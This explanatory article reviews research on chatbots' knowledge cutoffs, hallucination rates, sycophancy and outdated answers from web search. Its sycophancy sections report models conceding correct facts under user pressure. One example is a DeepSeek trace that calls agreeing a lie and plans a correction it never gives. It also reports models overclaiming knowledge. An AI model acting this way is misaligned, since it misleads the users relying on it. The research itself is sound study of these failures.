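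A model can often guess an economic figure by repeating the previous month's, and this would have given the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues excluded those facts when they measured knowledge, leaving 1,340. They also adjusted for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave rates unchanged. With these controls, a model that guessed at random would be right about 27% of the time.

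| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion weights) | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion weights) | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know fewer answers than it got right. In one example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but correctly guessed $55.51. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time.

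The difference between 76% and 38% somewhat exaggerates the problem, partly because the first figure covers the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226. The researchers' more detailed results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it guessed at the chance rate whenever it didn't know a fact, a score of 76% would mean it knew about 67%. GPT-5 would then have under-claimed by about 22 percentage points, not 38.

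The format also gave the model no way to express partial confidence. When GPT-5 said it did not know a fact from within its measured knowledge period, its answer was still right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts from after that period. A model that is 75% sure of a price doesn't quite know it, but "I do not know" would be misleading, so a calibrated model would have needed an option such as "probably $55.51".

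The two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but were right only slightly more often than chance. They were almost as accurate on facts they denied knowing, so their claims did little to predict their accuracy. Each of the four larger models was more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts it denied knowing, even when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period.

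### Claims that outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues also compared the date at which each model's accuracy dropped off with the date at which it stopped claiming to know. For GPT-5, both dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge for one quarter beyond the point where their accuracy dropped off. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later.

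These dates depend partly on how large a drop counts as the end of a model's knowledge. With a different threshold, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven. Llama is therefore the better-supported example of a model that claims its knowledge extends later than it does.

Pęzik and colleagues' news questions suggest a possible reason. On those questions, Llama 3.3's knowledge of news first dropped in February 2023, the same quarter in which its claims to know financial facts ended. Llama may have claimed to know the figures for any period whose news it knew, even though it had not retained the figures. If so, its claims roughly matched the end of its training data but overstated how much of that data it had retained. A single date can't describe where a model's knowledge ends when its knowledge of different subjects ends almost two years apart.

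In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the model to assume an earlier date, for example 31 May 2023 for a question about inflation in June, and to answer as it would have then. The rate at which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 behaved similarly. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 37% to 46%, and its accuracy also stayed about the same.

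For facts within its knowledge period, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions and got 82% of those right. For facts from after that period, its accuracy was 39%. An analyst who trusted the labels would therefore have overestimated GPT-5's ability to forecast.

The instruction asked GPT-5 to play a part, so its near-total denial is not simple evidence of poor self-knowledge. Someone pretending it is May should say they don't know the figure for June, but they should also answer without using it, which the models did not do. As in the tense experiment, a date in the prompt changed what the model said about its situation much more than it changed the answers that should have depended on the date.

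Qian and colleagues note that models may state their knowledge differently when they write freely instead of choosing from a list. The researchers also asked each question only once. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5, which has several successors, so the figures may not describe current products.

### How often current models guess

FinDendro lets a model say it doesn't know a value and still choose it. In ordinary use, though, a chatbot often has to decide whether to answer or decline. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models answer from memory, without web search. A wrong answer lowers the main score, but "I don't know" does not.

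The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which describes the current version of the test, defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

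In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A month earlier, its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most computation before an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of about 57%, even though it gives a wrong answer to only 12% of all the questions, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it did not answer correctly. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. The hallucination rate is the 12 wrong answers divided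 by the 21 questions it did not get right.

A weaker model might get 30 questions right and 12 wrong, and decline 58. Its hallucination rate would be 12 out of 70, or 17%, which looks much better than Fable 5.2's 57%. But it would make the same number of errors, and 29% of its definite answers would be wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable 5.2's. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the current list, at 8%, which is possible because a model doesn't need to know much to decline.

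The rate is still useful for the problem of dates. A model can rarely answer questions about events after its cutoff correctly from memory, so one that guesses on most questions it can't answer is a greater risk there than one that declines, however much it knows about earlier periods. The test does not measure this directly, because its questions cover general knowledge, not recent events.

A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. At the test's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than earlier Gemini models but had the same 88% hallucination rate. The rate was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4.

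The rate fell to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon, from Google's next generation of models. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because questions that a model answers correctly do not count towards its rate. Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in large language models. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

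The two kinds of test seem to give opposite results for OpenAI's 2025 models. GPT-5 denied knowing many financial facts that it could identify, while GPT-5.1 guessed on most of the general questions that it couldn't answer. The test formats may explain part of the difference. In FinDendro, a model that denied knowing a fact could still choose the right value, but in AA-Omniscience, a model that declined to answer had no chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that models have learned from most tests not to decline.

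Some models overstate what they know and others understate it, so a general instruction to be more cautious would not suit all of them. It might stop the Qwen models from claiming to know figures they were guessing. But GPT-5 was already right about most of the older facts it denied knowing, and more caution would lead it to deny knowing even more facts that it gets right.

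## Experiments on why chatbots hold to an error or give up a correct answer

Most of the tests described so far score a single answer. In an argument, the software adds each reply to the text that the model continues, so a wrong first answer affects later ones. People who write "It is 2022" usually carry on as if it were 2022, and a model trained on their text will tend to do the same. Post-training can have the opposite effect, making the model apologise and adopt the user's view. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to agree with a user who has given no good reason.

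### Errors that build on earlier errors

The best-known experiment on why chatbots hold to an error dates from the months after the Bing exchange. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one more false claim. For instance, a model that has written "Yes, 51 is a prime number" may go on to claim that 51 has no factors other than 1 and itself, although 3 × 17 = 51.

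When asked about these mistakes separately, the models could often recognise them: ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model commits too strongly to an early error and then makes others that it would otherwise have avoided, which they called snowballing. Bing's switch to claiming that the year was 2022, after it had twice denied that a film was out, fits this pattern.

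Both models are now old, and later ones can retract an error quickly. In January 2026, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first denied that 2027 was next year, then corrected themselves in the same reply. A model that writes a reasoning trace can also catch a mistake before it answers, but only if it has the knowledge to recognise it. It can check whether 3 divides 51, but it can't tell from its weights alone that the year it has just named is out of date.

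*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures the effect of commitment by presenting the same objection in two ways. In one version, the model receives the question and the objection together. In the other, it answers first, and its reasoning and answer stay in the conversation when it receives the objection. An experiment on misleading documents allows a rough comparison of the same kind.

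### When a document contradicts the model

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested what a model does when a document, a user and its own training all support different answers. Suppose a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1932. The researchers would give it a passage altered to say 1950, then have a user say they think it was 1941. The model's answer shows which of the three it followed. The researchers used 300 questions and scored each model only on those it answered correctly without the passage or the user's opinion.

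Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, followed the document over its own memory 57% of the time when no user interfered. When the user also made an unsupported wrong claim, the model followed the document 44% of the time and the user 22.5%. In the remaining third of cases, it kept its original answer or gave a different one.

The researchers repeated the test, but gave the model the document and the user's claim after it had answered. Three of the five models then followed the document less often. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 52% to 31%. The other two followed it more often, by one to three points. This is some evidence that models are harder to correct once they have answered, but the order of the material also changed, and the lower figures could include answers that switched to agree with the user.

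A document's influence also depends on how reliable it appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the source's answer more often when the prompt described the source as right on a larger share of earlier questions. Results from a lookup tool that the model had called were among the most persuasive. A user's report of the tool's result influenced most of the models nearly as much.

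Less direct evidence suggests that a model's confidence affects whether it changes its answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave models accurate reference notes after they had answered a question wrongly. Llama 3.1 corrected 80% of its errors in one set of fact-checking questions, but only 16% in TruthfulQA, a set about popular misconceptions. The model may be more confident in these misconceptions because they appear so often in its training data. The TruthfulQA notes may also have been less useful, because the researchers had to build them from whole Wikipedia pages. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model could be harder to sway when it gives its own answer a high probability.

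None of these three experiments uses true events from after a model's cutoff. He and colleagues' conflicting documents are deliberately false, and a model is scored as stubborn if it keeps the true answer, so a chatbot that repeated "not out yet" from a year-old article would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues' notes are accurate, but they correct errors about settled facts. A model asked about last month's election may have no stored answer, or one that was right until recently, so its rate of accepting a news report could be higher or lower than the rates in these studies.

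### Giving up correct answers

The opposite failure, giving up a correct answer, drew wide attention in November 2026, when UNESCO and University College London published *Can we trust AI on climate information?* The researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that they began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, and then invented evidence. Every model gave way on some questions, and some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

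Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. If a model began with 92 correct answers out of 100, a fall of 33 points would leave it with 59, so it would have given up a little over a third of its correct answers. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model "gave up on providing correct answers", which makes the fall sound more complete than those figures allow.

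About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first objection. This is the most telling result, because simple disagreement contains no evidence about the climate. Changing an answer only after the user invents a study is a somewhat different failure, since the model has seen something that looks like evidence. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces another sycophancy test, criticises an earlier benchmark for counting every changed answer as sycophantic, including justified changes.

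Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the UNESCO report gives no results for individual models in this test. Illingworth therefore tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini called the claim false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling it false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth had claimed to be a climate scientist.

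Nine conversations per product are too few to show that Claude and Gemini don't make this error. A chatbot that gave way in a quarter of such conversations would still have no failures in nine about 7.5% of the time.

Chatbots are more likely to give in when an argument goes on longer. In *SPINE* (2026), by Tang, Wei and colleagues at Texas A&M University and the University of Cincinnati, one language model played a user who held a false belief, never conceded and gave the tested model a new argument at every turn. Each conversation lasted up to 25 turns, ending early if the tested model stated the false belief as true. The table shows the results for 100 questions, each containing a false assumption.

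| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns | Correct fact still in the reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | No trace available |

The first two columns include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not give the correct fact even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which could have affected its own score. A human who checked 50 of the judgements on these questions agreed with 86% of them.

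The last column covers the conversations in which a model gave way and produced a trace at that point. In one, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but at the twelfth turn it agreed with the user that they weigh the cars. In its trace, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it did not include one in the reply. Tang and colleagues take such cases to mean that the models knew the answer and conceded to please the user.

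By the fifth turn, DeepSeek had given way on 50% of the questions when arguing with the researchers' simulated user, compared with 20% when they used prepared objections. The model's position weakened right after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of fallacious appeals to logic and 22% of plain disagreements. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

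The models gave way much less often when the user pressed them to endorse a stereotype. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only about a fifth of these conversations. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend ordinary facts. If so, the weakness on facts may not be a fixed limit of the technology.

A different study found much lower rates. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood, such as that a square has five sides, in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. These percentages count single responses, whereas SPINE counts whole conversations, and the choice of unit can greatly change the rate. If each response had an independent 12.3% chance of being wrong,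 a ten-response conversation would contain at least one error 73% of the time. At 0.08%, the figure would be under 1%. Responses in a real conversation are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

Newer products have also kept correct answers in small tests. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes how the presenter Mikah Sargent told GPT-6 three times that the capital of Australia was not Canberra, and three times that 51 was prime. It kept the right answer all six times. The article also reports that Cincinnati and Texas A&M researchers got chatbots to agree that the Earth was flat by pressing them repeatedly, in work presented at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Tianyu Jiang, who worked on that project and on SPINE, said that after a few turns the models "will give up". According to the University of Cincinnati, AI companies have made substantial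 changes since. Three polite objections are a mild test by SPINE's standards, so Sargent's result doesn't show how GPT-6 would respond to twenty.

### Whether sycophancy is about approval

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters like agreement. TWiT cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's views. A model trained on such ratings could learn to favor agreement over accuracy.

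Shapira and colleagues tested whether models give in to users to win their approval. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in the other that only a private grader would. In both, they said the score depended on accuracy alone. The user's wrong claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, the models followed the source more often. The researchers conclude that models treat the user's claim as information and give it too much weight.

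This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's trace about lying. The results may differ because the users applied different kinds of pressure. Users in Shapira and colleagues' experiment made one claim about an exam question, while those in SPINE argued for many turns and often appealed to emotion. A single claim could work mainly as information, while a long argument could make conciliatory text more likely regardless of the facts. None of these experiments tests that directly. Training on ratings could also have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight in general, and it would then do so even when no user is watching.

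### One scale or separate faults

If stubbornness and sycophancy were two ends of one scale, a model that gave way less to insistence would also learn less from good evidence. Some of Shapira and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested one was right, so some of Opus 5's resistance was a mistake.

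Instructions not to defer to the user had a similar effect within a single model. They mentioned only users, but they also made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in acceptance of reliable sources (0.87 for the four commercial models, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers switched off a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections.

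In this test, however, the prompt mostly just named a "reliable source" for an answer (an expert, a textbook or a tool) without giving the reasons for it. When Ma and colleagues gave their models a text to read, the two behaviours did not go together.

| Model | Dropped a correct answer after bare insistence | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 73.6% | 64.1% |
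| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion weights) | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models differ by 56 points in the middle column and by about 10 in the last. Qwen3 dropped a correct answer under insistence about a quarter as often as the Llama models, but was nearly as likely to correct a wrong one after seeing a note. The Llama models changed their answers more often in response to "Are you sure?" and a wrong suggestion than in response to relevant evidence. Small differences between the two columns mean little, because the middle column covers questions the model first answered correctly and the last covers questions it first got wrong.

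Training gave mixed results. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on the fact-checking questions, it gave way 33 points less often but accepted 54 points fewer corrections from notes. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training made it give way 42 points less often and accept about 10 points more corrections. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept corrections improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets, but the same approach did so on only one set for Qwen3.

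He et al. provide the strongest evidence that the faults can be separated. They applied several existing methods to Qwen3.5-9B, along with one of their own. Their method first asks the model to quote the user's pressure and the relevant information, then reduces the influence of the pressure and increases that of the information.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the document |
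|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Rewriting the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant text | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Giving everything in the added text more weight | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| He and colleagues' method | 6.0% | 60.2% |

With the two older methods, both rates fall or both rise, as the one-scale view predicts, while the new method moves them in opposite directions. When the researchers applied the new method to randomly chosen words instead, the model followed the user more and the document less, so the improvement came from picking out the right words. A simpler remedy also helped in conversations where the user contradicted the document. A system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims raised Qwen3.8-27B's use of the document from 31% to 61%.

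On this evidence, stubbornness and sycophancy are related but separate faults. A model has a general readiness to change its answer, which a crude remedy raises or lowers in every case. It also has some ability to tell evidence from a user's insistence, and this can improve without making the model more stubborn. Ma and colleagues found that the internal components behind the two faults overlap substantially, which helps explain why crude remedies are so common. The last row of the table shows that the faults can still be separated.

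### A phone's clock, a news page and "trust me"

A user's correction deserves much more weight when it concerns the current date than when it concerns a settled fact such as the cause of climate change. The model's training data includes a large body of research on climate change, but the model has no way to know what year it is, which nearly everyone else knows. A chatbot that accepts a user's word that the year is 2026 is therefore not being sycophantic. Training a model to keep its answers on settled facts when users disagree could make it worse at accepting the year, although none of the studies covered here has tested that.

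The date on a phone is stronger evidence than the user's word alone, because phones normally take the date from a network and are rarely wrong by a year. But the model has only the user's report of what the screen shows. Shapira and colleagues' finding about reported tool results suggests that most current models would give such a report considerable weight. Bing instead proposed that the phone had a virus, which was much less likely than Bing being wrong.

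A news page is even stronger evidence if the model's own search tool found it, because a page the user pasted could be forged. Gemini 3 wrongly claimed that the articles Karpathy gave it were forgeries. Even a genuine page can be out of date. For example, a March 2026 report that a film "opens in May" is weak evidence of whether the film is out in August.

"Trust me" is almost no evidence, because a user who was right, mistaken or joking could just as easily write it. If the model already doubts the user's claim, neither the phrase nor a fourth repetition should change that doubt much. A model that rejects the clock and the news page but gives in to "trust me" would be ignoring evidence and yielding to pressure in the same conversation. Bing rejected both the phone and the appeal for trust, so its transcript shows stubbornness but not whether it distinguished between them.

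Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a chatbot's change of answer by the evidence it had at the time, since it cannot see the correct answer it will be marked against. By that standard, a chatbot misled by a convincing forgery may have reasoned well. A chatbot that rejects the year shown by the clock and search results, then accepts it because the user has become upset, has reasoned badly even though its final answer is correct.

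## How often chatbots with web search still give outdated answers

Even with web search, the leading chatbots give outdated answers, and how often they do depends heavily on the question. In tests, the best products choose the right answer to more than 90% of questions about the day's news. But when a request could lead them to recommend someone who has recently died, several of them do so about a third of the time.

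### Journalists' ratings of news answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate chatbots' answers about the news for the EBU report *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Between 24 May and 10 June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions. A total of 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers, and the main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

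The journalists found at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. Missing or wrong sources were the most common kind, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three products together. An answer can be correct and still cite the wrong page, so the 45% figure is a poor measure of how often answers were outdated.

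The study also found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, but this figure, too, includes errors unrelated to dates. Without misquotations, the published counts come to about 17%. A companion guide, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the remaining errors into eight types, of which only outdated information and wrong chronology concern time. Others include invented facts and mistaken causes. The study calls outdated information one of the most common problems but does not count the types separately, so the share of answers with a significant date error could be anything up to about 17%.

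Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in tests between 28 and 30 May, after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Bing had once made a similar mistake, stating two dates correctly but comparing them wrongly. ChatGPT cited a page that, according to the toolkit, contained the right name. Gemini cited no source and told the user to look on the broadcaster's website, which suggests that it had not searched.

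When two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it also replied that this had not happened and suggested that the user was thinking of science fiction. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, adds that a chatbot named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

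The study tested products that are now old, with ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in a December 2024 round to 37% in this one, although the two rounds used partly different versions and questions. Yet the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

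The raters did not know which product had produced each answer, but they worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, which may have made them stricter. On the other hand, the organisers chose the questions well in advance, so the test included few developing stories.

### Questions about the day's news

A later test gave much better results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues collected articles daily from 9 to 22 February 2026 from six BBC services, each in a different language. They used a language model to turn the articles into 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers, about details such as which city would host a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six chatbots answered the questions with web search available, typically within 24 hours of an article's publication.

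| Chatbot | Correct, all questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the questions from the US and Canada service, chatbots that scored 89% to 97% with search scored only 51% to 61% without it. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

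Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had retrieved nothing, or nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but chatbots answered from English pages that put it at 10% to 12%. The researchers attribute these two groups, 71.5% of the errors, to retrieval, and observe that a chatbot that found the right source nearly always extracted the right answer.

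The classifiers labelled only 1.8% of the errors as confusion about time. That is probably an undercount, because they can put an answer based on last month's article in the "different details" group. The study was also unlikely to produce an error like Bing's, because every question gave the current date and described the event as real. The chatbot did not have to work out that time had passed or decide whether to believe the user.

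### How much the answer options helped

The five answer options also raised the scores. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked one day's questions with and without them. Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with the options and about 71% without.

Lucky guesses account for less than half of that gap. A chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed blindly at the other 29% would get about a fifth of those guesses right and score about 77%. The other ten points must come from the options helping in more useful ways, such as letting a chatbot rule out implausible ones or pick the figure closest to one it has found.

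People who ask about the news do not usually list possible answers, so the lower figure better reflects what they get. It may still be too high, because the questions in this version were precise and gave the date. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both versions, so the comparison between products is more reliable than the scores.

### When the question contains a mistake

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in some of the English questions to introduce a false premise. One was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people. The question asked who the six survivors were, and one option, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", was the article's description of the dead. The chatbots could choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

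Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 19–70% on questions with false premises. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises, and its score of 19% was close to the 17% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 78% of the false premises but was right only 46% of the time.

GPT-5 treated a user's mistaken account as fact and built an answer on it, which is the reverse of denying a real event. This resembles sycophancy, except that the user had expressed no opinion. The test used only 100 questions per chatbot, all written to mislead, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users get such answers. They do show that a chatbot can do well on accurate questions about the news without being good at recognizing inaccurate ones.

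### When a search finds both old and new pages

When a fact changes, older web pages can confuse a chatbot. Pages about a company's previous chief executive stay online, for example, whereas a news story published that morning has few older versions. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs.

With its own web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5% of the direct questions correctly. Across all types of prompt, however, it opened no web page in 53.6% of its searches and relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each result. On 8 August 2026, for example, the researchers gave it the date and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and job, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique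 Lores had taken over on 1 March. Searching for Chriss's name with the job was likely to find pages from before the change.

Walters and colleagues then gave seven model set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers based on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so the difference might partly reflect which questions they opened pages for. A further test suggests that reading the page helps. Google's Gemma 4 endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page, but none when the researchers put that page in the prompt.

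A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims even when given the current page. To see why, the researchers gave it a note naming a footballer's old club and a page naming the new one, then tracked the calculation through the model's layers. In the failed cases, the page influenced the model enough to rank the new club higher at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

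On harder questions, conflicting pages cause more errors than missing ones. For *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected difficult questions about facts that change quickly and tested 13 models on them. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. When the two best models made errors, they had often retrieved the necessary pages but were misled by other pages.

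This seems to contradict Suzgun and colleagues, who blame retrieval for most errors, but the two studies used different tasks. A chatbot asked about a detail from this morning's article has to find one of the few pages that mention it, while a chatbot asked about a record that has changed hands several times has to choose among many pages. Always trusting the newest page would not solve this, because a recent page may answer a slightly different question, such as who holds a national record instead of the world record. Outdated answers also accounted for most of the mistakes the researchers found in the benchmarks' own answer keys.

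### Recommending people who have died

All these tests specified which fact the chatbot should look up. Users often ask for something that depends on a recent fact without mentioning it. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) measured how much difference that makes. They used the database Wikidata to find deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, all later than any training cutoff the developers had reported. For each one, they wrote a direct question about the person and a request for recommendations that no longer suited that person.

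Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" The other request came from someone compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages, who wanted a new foreword by veteran British computer scientists who had spoken out about early design flaws. Hoare was an obvious choice because he had called his own invention of the null reference a "billion-dollar mistake".

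The direct question makes it fairly obvious what to search for. The anthology task requires the chatbot to work out several steps on its own. It must recognise that only a living author can write a new foreword, and that Hoare, who was born in 1934, may have died since its training data ended. It must then search for news of him, remove him from the list and check his replacement in the same way. A chatbot that skips the check can argue well for Hoare and describe his work accurately, even though he cannot write the foreword.

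The researchers kept a request only if the model recommended the person in all three trial answers without search. If the model stopped recommending the person once search was on, its search had very probably turned up the death. They tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. Six used their developers' own search tools, and the table shows the results for deaths in those six.

| Model | Direct question, high effort | Recommendation, low effort | Recommendation, high effort |
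|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 32.5% | 34.5% |

At high effort, accuracy on the direct question was at least 96.5% in every set-up but one. Accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points from the direct question to the recommendation at high effort, and by 40.5 points at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low effort.

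To find out why, Phukan and colleagues gave all eight models a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 set-ups, at least 75% of the failures involving deaths occurred when the model either did not search or searched only for other things. The system prompt gave the date and the model's cutoff, and included an instruction to search for any fact that might have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 still ran no search on 23% of these requests at high effort and 68% at low effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost as often as the other models.

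A chatbot can search the web for a person's work and still miss that the person has died. For example, a user wanted to commission a new landscape from a veteran British artist known for drawing on an iPad. Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad landscapes, found articles about them and recommended him, although he had died on 11 June 2026. When asked directly in the same set-up whether Hockney was alive, it correctly answered that he had died.

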